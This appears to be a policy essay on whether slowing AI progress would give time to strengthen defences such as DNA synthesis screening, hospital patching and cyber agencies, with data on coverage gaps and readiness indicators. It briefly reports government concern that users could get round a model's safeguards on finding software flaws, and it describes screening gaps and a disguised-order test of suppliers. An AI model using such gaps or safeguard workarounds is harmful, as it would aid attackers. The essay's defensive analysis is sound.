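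- **weakest link:** protection depends on the smallest effort, as when attackers enter where the wall is lowest
- **total effort:** protection depends on the sum, as when the wall's strength reflects the work of all its builders
- **best shot:** protection depends on the largest effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

DNA synthesis screening is close to a weakest-link defence, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check orders. Cleaner air depends on total effort, since each extra building with clean air prevents some infections. Vaccine design is a best-shot defence, because one good design can serve the whole world if its owners share it and factories can make enough. Some defences, such as software patches, combine these patterns. One good patch serves every user of a program, but a single computer without it may let an attacker into a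 hospital's network.

Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort falls furthest short in the best-shot case, where everyone can wait for somebody else to act, and least short in the weakest-link case, where nobody can leave the work to others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this in experiments. But Varian showed that when members' costs differ, the member who finds security most expensive sets the level for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include a very weak member, so a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it grows.

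### When one supplier in ten does not screen

Suppose 90% of DNA suppliers screen and their checks never fail. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can simply order from one of them, and the other 90% protect nobody. An attacker who doesn't know must guess, and each refusal carries a risk. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen, and q the chance that a refusal ends the attempt, because the police find the buyer or the buyer gives up. If the attacker chooses at random and otherwise keeps trying, then

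chance of success = (1 − c) / (1 − c + c × q).

| Suppliers that screen | Success if 1 in 10 refusals ends the attempt | Success if half of refusals do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 95% |
| 20% | 98% | 89% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% |
| 80% | 71% | 33% |
| 90% | 53% | 18% |

Even in the last column, 90% coverage stops only 82% of attackers. But if the risk of exposure also deters half of would-be attackers from ordering, only 9% of them get the DNA, and protection slightly exceeds 90%.

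IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes a more detailed model of this kind, developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. In the model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% made little difference, but the benefit grew rapidly once coverage passed 50–60%. This is why Sentinel Bio aims for 80% coverage, which the essay describes as a goal and not a sharp threshold. Sentinel Bio staff wrote the essay, and the organisation funds screening projects.

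Screening has been compared to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Fewer than 2% of cars had one in the cities that adopted it, but thieves couldn't tell which, so car theft fell sharply. The comparison may be too hopeful, because someone planning a biological attack may need to succeed only once and may care less about being caught than a professional car thief, who risks arrest with every theft.

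Deterrence also depends on secrecy, so IFP advises against publishing lists of suppliers that screen. The new US policy makes the lists hard to keep secret, because researchers who must buy from certified suppliers need to know which ones are certified.

### Suppliers and countries outside the system

Estimates of coverage vary widely, partly because some count sales and others count companies. NTI estimates that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who agree to screen, hold about 80% of the world market, which would leave roughly one order in five unscreened. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify, though others may screen without advertising it. The number of suppliers that don't screen matters more than their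 sales if an attacker is free to choose among them, so the 80% figure is less reassuring than it seems.

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) reports that most countries have no explicit screening requirement. Researchers interviewed across 15 African countries said their suppliers did little or no screening. Mehta and Hopkins find no national policy in China or India, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the consortium and say they screen.

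Screening coverage depends heavily on China. Of the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, 25% are in the United States, 11% in the EU and 33% in China, according to IFP. If every American and European supplier screened and nobody else did, coverage would be 36%, which is below the range where IFP's model shows large gains. Adding China's suppliers would bring it to 69%.

American rules can reach some foreign suppliers, because US buyers account for 30–40% of purchases. Mehta and Hopkins think such rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. IFP knows of a German supplier that improved its screening because customers wanted to qualify for US grants. Suppliers with no American customers don't have this incentive.

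Disease surveillance has gaps too. The World Health Organization reported that 68% of countries could sequence the Covid-19 virus in January 2022, two years into the pandemic, up from 54% in March 2021. Even in the United States, metagenomic sequencing covers only a small part of the population. These gaps do less harm than a gap in screening, because a country that detects a virus can warn all the others. But they give the virus time to spread before it reaches somewhere that can recognise it.

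### WannaCry

The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how much damage can follow when a patch exists but many organisations haven't installed it. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks computers so that attackers can demand payment. In March, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw WannaCry used. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, which ran national computer systems for England's health service, told hospitals to install the patch. On 12 May, WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

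The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. The other 46 were not infected but were disrupted, some because they shut down systems as a precaution and others because they shared data with an infected trust. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The damage would have been greater if a security researcher had not found a way to stop the program that evening.

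Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the trusts could have patched them. About 5% of the NHS's equipment still used Windows XP, for which Microsoft no longer issued routine patches. On the day of the attack, Microsoft released a patch for XP as well, a step that its *Customer guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) called "highly unusual". Trusts could also have protected themselves without a patch by configuring their firewalls properly.

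Nobody in central government knew which trusts were exposed. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve. The Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed the alerts. Infected trusts tended to be large. The National Audit Office had limited evidence on why, but some trusts said that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to manage. This fits Varian's point that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow.

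### The weak points in software today

Many organisations are still in a similar position. Hospitals take more than a year on average to apply critical updates to their equipment. In May 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were breaking basic security-related requirements. Some had never changed the default passwords on their equipment. Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 10 in October 2025, so owners who neither upgrade nor enrol for extended updates are in the position XP users were in. Volunteer-run open-source projects get more reports of flaws than they can handle.

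Ee and Kraprayoon argue that hospitals, utilities and ports have survived with weak security partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI could end that protection by making attacks cheaper. If breaking into a small clinic costs $10,000 and brings in $2,000, criminals leave it alone. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the same clinic becomes worth attacking, even though its security is no worse. In Varian's model, too, attackers give up once their costs are high enough relative to what they could gain. Below that threshold, defenders must do everything they can.

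Regulators could count some of these weak points before an attack. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), which compares Chile's rules on reporting software flaws with those of the United States, the EU and Britain, proposes measuring the share of regulated operators that lack a minimum ability, visible from outside, to receive and coordinate reports of flaws. Researchers can do this using public information. The results would show which water companies have nobody to contact about a flaw, but not how quickly the others make repairs.

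### How much coverage is enough

How long a country needs to strengthen its defences depends on which kind it is building. Suppose nine members of a group need 12 months to prepare and a tenth needs 60. A weakest-link defence takes 60 months to work because it needs every member, while a best-shot defence takes 12 because it needs only one. If the members are of equal size, a total-effort defence delivers 90% of its benefit after 12 months. A one-year slowdown in AI would therefore be long enough for the best-shot defence and most of the total-effort defence, but the weakest-link defence would not work for another four years.

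Waiting for everyone to be ready could mean waiting indefinitely. If each of England's 236 trusts independently had a 99% chance of meeting a deadline, the chance that all would meet it would be 0.99²³⁶, or about 9%. For 700 DNA suppliers, it would be less than 0.1%. A rule that AI may advance only when every country is ready would also let any one country hold up the rest by doing nothing.

A workable pacing target therefore has to specify which gaps are tolerable. IFP's 80% target does this for screening, and the table suggests how others could do the same.

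| Defence | Gap that may be tolerable | Gap to close first |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | a minority of suppliers that attackers can't identify | large producing countries with no screening law |
| Software | old machines cut off from other systems | flaws in components that many organisations share |
| Cleaner air | buildings where few people gather | hospitals and crowded buildings |
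| Vaccines | countries with no developers of their own | countries with no reliable supply of doses |
| Outbreak detection | towns whose residents soon pass through monitored places | regions where no laboratory could identify a new virus |

Whether a gap in coverage is tolerable also depends on how much harm it could allow. A society might accept that one hospital in twenty is open to ransomware, but not that one would-be attacker in twenty can obtain a pandemic virus. A gap in the screening meant to stop such attackers is tolerable only if other defences can cover it.

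### Protecting, isolating and paying for the weakest

The cheapest way to protect many weak organisations is often to repair a product they all use. Ee and Kraprayoon would give high priority to such shared products, and to essential services that would be slow to recover. A damaged water plant could take days to restore, while a well-protected power grid may be back within hours. But shared products can also spread harm. Attackers recently put malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used component of AI software, and stole login details from people who installed it. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports.

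Operators can isolate weak systems that nobody can repair soon. This can disrupt work. When NHS hospitals disconnected scanners, they could not send the images to doctors elsewhere. But separation can greatly reduce the damage from a breach. Suppose each of 40 hospitals has a 2% chance of a breach in a year. If they share one open network and any breach disables all of them, the chance of a breach somewhere is 55%, and the expected loss is 22 hospitals. If each breach stays within one hospital, the expected loss is 0.8. Separation turns a weakest-link problem into something closer to a total-effort problem, where each hospital's security contributes separately to the outcome.

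Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' strategy also aims to limit the spread of damage, so that attackers doubt a biological attack would succeed or grow. Early detection, clean air and vaccines all help, whichever supplier or country let the attacker through. But because people have to meet, these measures can't contain an outbreak as completely as separate networks contain a computer program.

Richer countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for defences elsewhere, as an example based on Varian's model shows. Suppose three countries each value a working defence at 1, and it works with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is the lowest effort any of them makes. A unit of effort costs two of them 0.1 and the third 0.4. Left alone, the third country stops when the defence is 60% reliable, and extra effort by the others achieves nothing. The best level for the group is 80%, which would leave the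 third country 0.08 worse off and each of the others 0.13 better off. The other two could therefore cover the third country's loss and still gain.

For screening, the payment could be fairly small. Free software already checks sequences, and IFP cites a British estimate that mandatory screening would return £3.50 in avoided pandemic losses for every £1 spent. Zakaria and colleagues find that suppliers outside the system often lack a national policy or the money to screen, and do not necessarily object to screening. The researchers propose starting with basic checks of sequences and customers, then raising the standard later. If rich countries demand the most advanced screening at once, small suppliers may not take part. But basic checks could become permanent, so the first agreement should include dates for raising the standard and money to help suppliers meet it.

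## Whether time gained would be spent on defence

Critics of a slowdown object that delay does not strengthen defences by itself. Someone has to start the work and keep funding it, and governments tend to pay for protection when they are frightened. If slower AI progress made officials less worried, they might use the extra months badly or not at all.

### Panic and neglect

The best evidence that time gained might not be spent on defence comes from public health. Governments have repeatedly spent heavily on disease during an outbreak and lost interest afterwards, a pattern that the World Bank and others call "panic and neglect".

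SARS, a coronavirus, killed nearly 800 people in 2002–03 and then disappeared. By 2016, a team in Texas led by Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi had manufactured a SARS vaccine but could not get funding for human trials. Hotez said in March 2020 that with the money, they could have been ready to test it when Covid-19 appeared. The vaccine might not have worked against the new virus, but developers had more than 16 years between the outbreaks, far longer than any slowdown Amodei has proposed for AI. Over roughly the same period, the main US grant for hospital preparedness fell from about $515 million a year to $276 million, before adjusting for inflation.

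After Ebola reached the United States in 2014, Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money within about three months. When Zika arrived in 2016, Congress took more than seven months to approve $1.1 billion, and officials moved unspent Ebola money to Zika in the meantime. By early 2018 the remaining Ebola money was running out, and the CDC planned to scale back its epidemic prevention work in 39 of 49 countries. Congress later provided enough money to avoid much of that cutback.

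Covid-19 killed over a million Americans, but Congress funded little of the preparedness plan that followed. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, drugs, tests and early warning. The House of Representatives approved about $10 billion for public health and preparedness that November, but the version of the bill that became law in 2022 contained none of that money. Some agencies' annual budgets did rise, but by hundreds of millions of dollars rather than tens of billions.

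In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, three months after cancelling Moderna's contract for a bird flu vaccine. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections, a claim many scientists disputed. So a defence can lose its funding through opposition as well as neglect, and more time gives opponents more opportunities to cut it.

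### Cuts at the US cyber agency

The same can happen in cybersecurity. CISA, the agency that helps protect US government networks and critical infrastructure, shrank while AI models were getting better at hacking. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) attributes the cuts partly to President Trump's anger at a former director who had said the 2020 election was secure.

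Press reports and members of Congress say that CISA has lost about a third of its workforce, and the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) confirms this with official figures.

| | Staff |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3,155 |
| September 2024 | 3,395 |
| September 2025 | 3,178 |
| March 2026 | 2,285 |

The number fell 33% from the 2024 figure. Most of the fall appears in the official count only after September 2025, although the press had reported nearly 1,000 departures by mid-2025. The official count probably lagged because many employees had agreed to resign but stayed on the payroll until the end of September.

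The administration's 2027 request would cut CISA's budget by about $385 million after transfers and other adjustments, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and cybersecurity professionals. Some reports have described the cut as $707 million. The request would leave CISA with $2.49 billion, 13% less than in 2025 and 4.5% less than in 2026. House Republicans have proposed $2.4 billion, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*.

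A lapse in funding weakened CISA further in the spring. In April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its acting director told Congress that staffing had fallen to about 40% during the shutdown and that the law barred much of the agency's usual outreach to infrastructure operators. MeriTalk's *CISA Barred From Key Cyber Outreach During Shutdown, Official Warns* adds that six technical specialists had resigned in a single day.

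The administration has since begun to rebuild CISA's workforce. On 25 November it said that CISA had added more than 200 people, expected to hire over 400 more and was exempt from the usual hiring limits, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026). The announcement followed the November outages at Microsoft and elsewhere, though officials said there was no sign of an attack behind them, WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports. Alarm may have sped up the hiring but did not start it, since CISA had already announced plans for more than 300 hires in March, before Mythos Preview.

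Adding 600 people to CISA's March workforce would not reverse the original cut. Even if nobody else left, the agency would have about 2,885 staff, close to the 2,865 positions in the administration's reduced budget and 15% below the 2024 level. According to MeriTalk's *Mullin* (2026), Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said in June that rebuilding would take about 12 months, perhaps longer, after the Senate confirmed a new director. The nominee, Michael LoSapio, had still not been confirmed at a hearing on 19 November, where he would not commit to asking for more money or staff.

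LoSapio argued that spending more does not necessarily improve security. He is right that staff numbers measure effort rather than protection. In a letter asking Congress's auditors to study the cuts, the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) concedes that little is known about their effects. But state officials and companies have reported slower responses and less support, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026). Both politicians are Democrats criticising a Republican administration, so an independent audit would be better evidence.

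### When defenders used the time

Other cases show that governments and companies can use time well. In the 1990s, many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that the country spent about $100 billion on repairs. The federal government told its agencies to finish repairing their most important systems by the end of March 1999, nine months before the new year. The share of those systems that were ready rose from 61% in November 1998 to 92% at the deadline and 99.9% by December 1999.

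Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, though a ground system for US spy satellites failed for several hours. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia spent far less than the United States on Y2K repairs and also had few problems, so some of the American spending was probably wasted. But those countries depended less on computers and benefited from repairs that international software companies had already made. Even if some repairs were unnecessary, the episode shows that thousands of organisations can finish a dull technical job on time.

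The smallpox stockpile had no such deadline. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, officials feared that terrorists might release smallpox. The United States had about 15 million doses of vaccine, and in November 2001 it ordered 155 million more from Acambis for $428 million. By the end of 2002 the government said it had enough for the whole population, counting older vaccine that could be diluted.

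The government found it harder to use the vaccine than to buy it. It hoped to vaccinate about half a million health workers, but fewer than 40,000 agreed, partly because of side effects and partly because no attack came. The stockpile also needed continued spending. Officials later let some 20 million doses of a newer, safer smallpox vaccine expire, and when the related disease mpox began to spread in 2022, the national stockpile held only about 2,400 usable doses of that vaccine.

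Operation Warp Speed, the model for Ee and Kraprayoon's proposal, worked faster because the government took on the financial risk. From May 2020, the program spent more than $10 billion and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which vaccines would succeed. Delivery again lagged behind purchasing. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 2.8 million had received a first dose by then.

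| | Date that would not move | Someone responsible for paying | Threat that people could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 repair | yes | owners of each system | yes, by setting a test computer's clock forward |
| Smallpox stockpile | no | federal government | partly, through the anthrax letters |
| Operation Warp Speed | no, only targets the government set itself | federal government | yes |
| Slowdown of AI | only if it has a fixed end | large companies, for their own software, but often nobody for shared code or small hospitals | increasingly for software, hardly for biology |

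All three successes had someone responsible for paying and a threat that people took seriously, while only one had a fixed deadline. Three successes chosen with hindsight cannot prove which condition matters most. But a threat alone is not enough, because the panic-and-neglect cases also began with a visible threat, and funding declined once it had passed.

Slowing AI would not ensure that anyone pays for defensive work. In a commentary for Federal News Network, Jeffrey Martin of the security company Xint complains that nobody has funded the repair of the flaws that Mythos found. He sells tools for finding such flaws, but the backlog of unpatched open-source software supports his claim.

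A slowdown could give system owners a deadline for strengthening their defences, but it would be a weak one because governments could extend it, and owners who expect an extension have little reason to hurry. For example, a 2005 US law required more secure driving licences by 2008, but the government repeatedly extended the deadline, and airports did not begin enforcing the rule until 2025.

### The restrictions of June 2026

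In June the US government briefly restricted some of the most capable models, which is a small test of how people use the time gained. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that the government also barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model.

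According to Anthropic, the government worried that users could get round the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with finding software flaws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that senior executives then negotiated with the Commerce Department, and that officials told them the restrictions would end once the company had dealt with the security concerns. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) records that the order ended on 30 June. Fable 5 returned with extra cybersecurity safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

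The condition for lifting the order therefore concerned only the model. Nobody had to show that hospitals or software maintainers were better prepared. Defenders who used the two models lost access along with everyone else, although Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. During those 18 days, open-source maintainers working at their average pace between May and November would have patched only about 60 of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

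The government did take defensive steps that month, but most came from an executive order of 2 June, ten days before the restriction. Edwards (2026), in *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models*, describes a 30-day deadline for CISA to issue new instructions to federal agencies and a clearinghouse to coordinate finding, checking and fixing flaws. Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) reports that CISA's acting director said agencies should concentrate on the riskiest flaws instead of rushing to install every patch, and that he expected to make about 180 job offers by the end of June. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* reports that in July the government launched Gold Eagle, a programme that coordinates the search for flaws in critical infrastructure and gives more companies access to advanced models.

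Alarm about Mythos produced action within about two months, but the restriction itself produced few identifiable results. The 18-day restriction is a weak test of a real slowdown because it was too short for most work, nobody knew how long it would last, and developers could keep improving their models in private. Defenders would have had a better chance with a date announced in advance and continued access to the restricted models.

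Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' private access to Mythos may have been all that some software companies needed to patch their products before the model became more widely available. They argue that biological defences take far longer, so officials who wait for a dangerous biological model before acting will have few options besides banning it. They also warn that developers who expect a sudden ban on their product may not report a dangerous capability, which would deprive defenders of warning time.

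### After the 2023 call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading company agreed to the pause, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

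Governments did become more active. Leading companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July, and in October President Biden signed the order that led to the first US funding rule on DNA synthesis screening. Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November and set up what became AISI. The letter was only one of several causes, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already drawn attention to AI. But these steps show that alarm can lead to defensive work without any delay in AI development.

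Defenders can also easily let time pass, as the years after the letter show. Mythos Preview appeared about 37 months after it, slightly more time than the hospitals in the earlier example needed to replace their weakest systems. Over that period, CISA shrank and the White House missed its deadline for a new screening policy. Extra months under the same conditions would probably have achieved little. Advocates of a slowdown can answer that nobody in 2023 had forecast Mythos precisely enough for defenders to act on, whereas defenders now have a list of known flaws and know roughly when the next models will spread.

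### Whether a slowdown would reduce alarm

A successful slowdown might remove the fear that pays for defence. If no new model shocks anyone for a year, a finance minister may see less reason to fund respirators. A rough calculation shows when this would matter. Let D be the months that a slowdown adds before attackers have a capability. If defenders also reduce their effort by a share y for M months, they lose y × M months of work, so the slowdown helps only if

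y × M < D.

Suppose a six-month slowdown leads hospitals to do a quarter less work on defence. If this lasts only as long as the slowdown, they lose 1.5 months of work and still gain 4.5 months overall. If it lasts three years, they lose nine months, and their shortfall grows from 22 months to 25. A brief loss of urgency is therefore tolerable, but a lasting budget cut could cancel the benefit. CISA's losses show that cuts of this size can happen even without a slowdown.

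It is uncertain whether a slowdown would calm people, because a government that limits an important industry signals that the danger is serious, as Covid-19 lockdowns did. Nobody should allow a disaster merely to raise money for defence, and the repair of the year 2000 computer bug shows that people will pay before a disaster if they can see the problem for themselves. Public tests could make the risks from AI visible in the same way. When AISI shows that a model can break into a difficult simulated network, hospital managers learn something about their own risk without anyone being hurt. Fewer such demonstrations are possible in biology, because publishing a convincing one could help an attacker.

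### Committing the money in advance

Governments could commit money to defensive work before the slowdown begins, so that the work continues even if interest later fades. In 2004 Congress created Project BioShield, with $5.6 billion to buy medical countermeasures over ten years, so that companies could count on a buyer. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a trust fund for disease surveillance that would also run for several years and offer matching grants to state and local governments.

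A later legislature can undo such promises. Congress moved part of the BioShield money to other work. It also set up a public health fund in 2010 that was meant to receive $15 billion over its first ten years, then cut it by more than $6 billion in 2012 to help pay for doctors' fees. In a January 2026 statement, Congress told CISA to keep its workforce at the level Congress had funded, according to Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026). Two months later, CISA had fewer people than even the administration's reduced plan allowed for.

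Governments find it harder to take back money they have already handed over. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation signed binding agreements to pay $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries, with the World Bank guaranteeing the payments. A similar fund could pay open-source maintainers or equip small hospitals throughout a slowdown, even if public interest in AI faded.

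Governments could also make AI developers pay for defences. Developers' current contributions, such as Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security, are voluntary. A 1% levy on an industry with $100 billion in annual revenue would raise $1 billion a year, more than the $800 million a year that Operation Patchlight would cost. People would keep using existing models during a slowdown, so the levy would keep raising money after alarm faded. Developers would pass some of the cost on to customers, and a foreign company that gives its models away might pay nothing.

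A levy also does not ensure that anyone spends the money. American electricity customers paid into a fund for nuclear waste from 1983 to 2014. The fund now holds over $40 billion, but the country still has no permanent place to store the waste, because politicians could not agree on a site. A levy for AI defence would need, from the start, an agency with the authority to sign contracts.

The most demanding way to get the time spent on defence is to lift the limits on AI in stages, each only after specific defences reach a measurable standard. AI companies would then have a commercial reason to help hospitals and software maintainers, because their next model would depend on it. But people who want AI stopped for other reasons would benefit from keeping the defences unfinished, and governments could save money by doing nothing while the companies waited. One remedy is to set a date when the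 limits expire unless legislators vote to renew them. Defenders would then have a deadline, and officials who had neglected the work would have to ask publicly for more time.

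## Measures of readiness that could set the pace of AI

Lifting limits on AI as defences improve would require someone to measure those defences. AI companies already have rules for delaying a dangerous model, but these rules depend on what the model can do and how well the company controls it.

### What developers measure now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. In biology, a model is rated High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out what they should be.

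The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks. Anthropic promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold only if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, though it says it would consider pausing in other cases too.

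None of these thresholds depends explicitly on how well hospitals, software maintainers or DNA suppliers are prepared. OpenAI's comes closest, because a model can be rated Critical for exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. If such systems became harder to attack, a model that qualifies today might no longer qualify. But OpenAI doesn't define "hardened". A model that could break into only poorly protected systems might also never be rated Critical, even if it were very dangerous to small hospitals.

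Both companies also promise to help outside defenders. OpenAI says it will contribute to pandemic preparedness and cyber defence, and Anthropic will give policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to new biological threats, but neither promises to wait for the results. Other developers have similarly structured policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies, lists capability thresholds as a shared component, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels.

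OpenAI's decisions in 2026 followed the same pattern. It slowed its training in August because it wanted stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of alignment before starting its largest planned run, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the company's first Critical rating. GPT-6 Cyber received the same rating in November, when OpenAI released it to selected customers. The company had used GPT-6 Cyber to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. It had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, but its framework did not require it to delay the release until the patches were installed.

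The companies could take outside defences into account without rewriting their thresholds. Anthropic wants developers to make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic attacks significantly more likely, and reliable DNA synthesis screening could be part of that argument. Anthropic's risk reports, due every three to six months, can also cover any other relevant factor. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and these could also include figures on outside defences.

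A binding rule would have to come from outside the AI companies, because they can rewrite their own policies. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and it revised its threshold for new biological weapons in May (Anthropic, 2026). Revisions are reasonable while the science is young, but a company under commercial pressure should not be able to change the conditions for its own next model.

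### What went wrong with health-security scores

The Global Health Security Index, published by NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in October 2019, used 140 questions to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their readiness for pandemics. The United States came first with 83.5, Britain second with 77.9 and New Zealand 35th. Within two years, the United States and Britain had both suffered very high death tolls from Covid-19, while New Zealand had kept the virus out almost entirely.

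The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death. This is stronger evidence than the three countries above, one of which, New Zealand, had the advantage of being remote. Trust mattered more than preparedness scores. Assuming the link with trust was causal, they estimated that the world might have had 40% fewer infections if people everywhere had trusted one another at least as much as Danes do.

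Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *BMJ Global Health*. Countries with better laboratories record more of their Covid-19 deaths and tend to have older populations, so a crude comparison makes them look worse than they are. After adjusting for both, the researchers found that countries with higher scores on the index tended to have fewer excess deaths, though the United States was a striking exception. Some of the researchers had worked on the index, but their adjustments address a real flaw in the simpler comparisons.

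Even on this reading, the index could not have shown whether a particular country was ready. Many of its questions were about whether a country had a plan, a law or a laboratory, and a government can have all three and use them badly. Measuring performance is more informative. The non-profit Resolve to Save Lives promotes a target called 7-1-7, under which a country detects an outbreak within seven days, reports it within one and completes its first response within another seven. In a study of 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies in five countries, only about a quarter met all three limits. Unlike an index score of 83.5, those results show officials which step was slow.

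### Six candidate indicators

A readiness indicator should therefore record what happens when someone tests a defence. These six cover most of the defences that governments could build before an attack:

- **Patching time:** days from the release of an urgent patch until 90% of a random sample of devices in hospitals, power companies and water companies have installed it. An isolated device counts as protected. A device too old to receive the patch stays in the sample, because otherwise operators could improve their figures by neglecting it.
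- **Repair rate:** the share of confirmed serious flaws in important open-source software that maintainers fix within 90 days of a report.
- **Screening rate:** the share of undercover orders for dangerous sequences that DNA suppliers stop, alongside the share of legitimate orders they wrongly refuse.
- **Vaccine speed:** days from the release of a virus's sequence, in an unannounced exercise, until 100,000 doses or harmless substitutes reach clinics.
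- **Detection point:** the share of people who would have caught a virus by the time a laboratory raised the alarm. Organisers could test this by adding harmless genetic markers to wastewater samples in growing amounts, without telling the laboratory.
- **Respirator supply:** usable respirators in stock, divided by the number that essential workers would need each day.

| Indicator | Who measures it now | Latest value | How good the evidence is |
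|---|---|---|---|
| Patching time | Verizon and Qualys measure related times, but not for critical services as a group | unknown | Weak. About 9% of Qualys's cases had no near-term prospect of a fix, so some sectors may never reach 90% |
| Repair rate | Anthropic, for its own reports | at most about 39% of those made by 22 May, after more than five months | Fair, though it includes minor flaws and misses silent fixes |
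| Screening rate | nobody regularly, though NIST is due to start | 2 of 38 suppliers stopped the orders in a test published in 2024 | Weak, because the test is old and used only disguised orders |
| Vaccine speed | nobody, in an exercise | 332 days to the first dose in the real Covid-19 response | Good for 2020, but no guide to how fast the system would be now |
| Detection point | SecureBio, in simulations | median of 1.2% for a virus that sheds like SARS-CoV-2 | Weak until a blind test confirms it |
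| Respirator supply | US government, without regular publication | about 19 days in January 2022 | Out of date |

The screening figure comes from a test in which Kevin Esvelt and two colleagues, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised genetic material of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped it. The test is weak evidence of how suppliers handle ordinary orders or how well today's software works, but it shows why suppliers' own statements about their screening are not enough.

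By a rough calculation based on the earlier assumptions, essential workers would need 38.5 million N95 respirators a day, so the US national stockpile of early 2020 would have lasted less than eight hours. By January 2022 the stockpile held about 750 million, enough for 19 days, but the government then gave many to the public. Many of the rest may now be expiring.

Some of these indicators would be cheap to improve. A random sample of about 400 devices would be enough to estimate a 90% installation rate to within three percentage points if each device were patched independently. Devices in the same hospital usually depend on the same administrators, so inspectors would need several times that number, spread over many sites. Anthropic has already proposed binding, sector-specific patching schedules for critical infrastructure, and inspectors could collect the data while enforcing them. Anthropic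 also recommends live drills for severe biological events.

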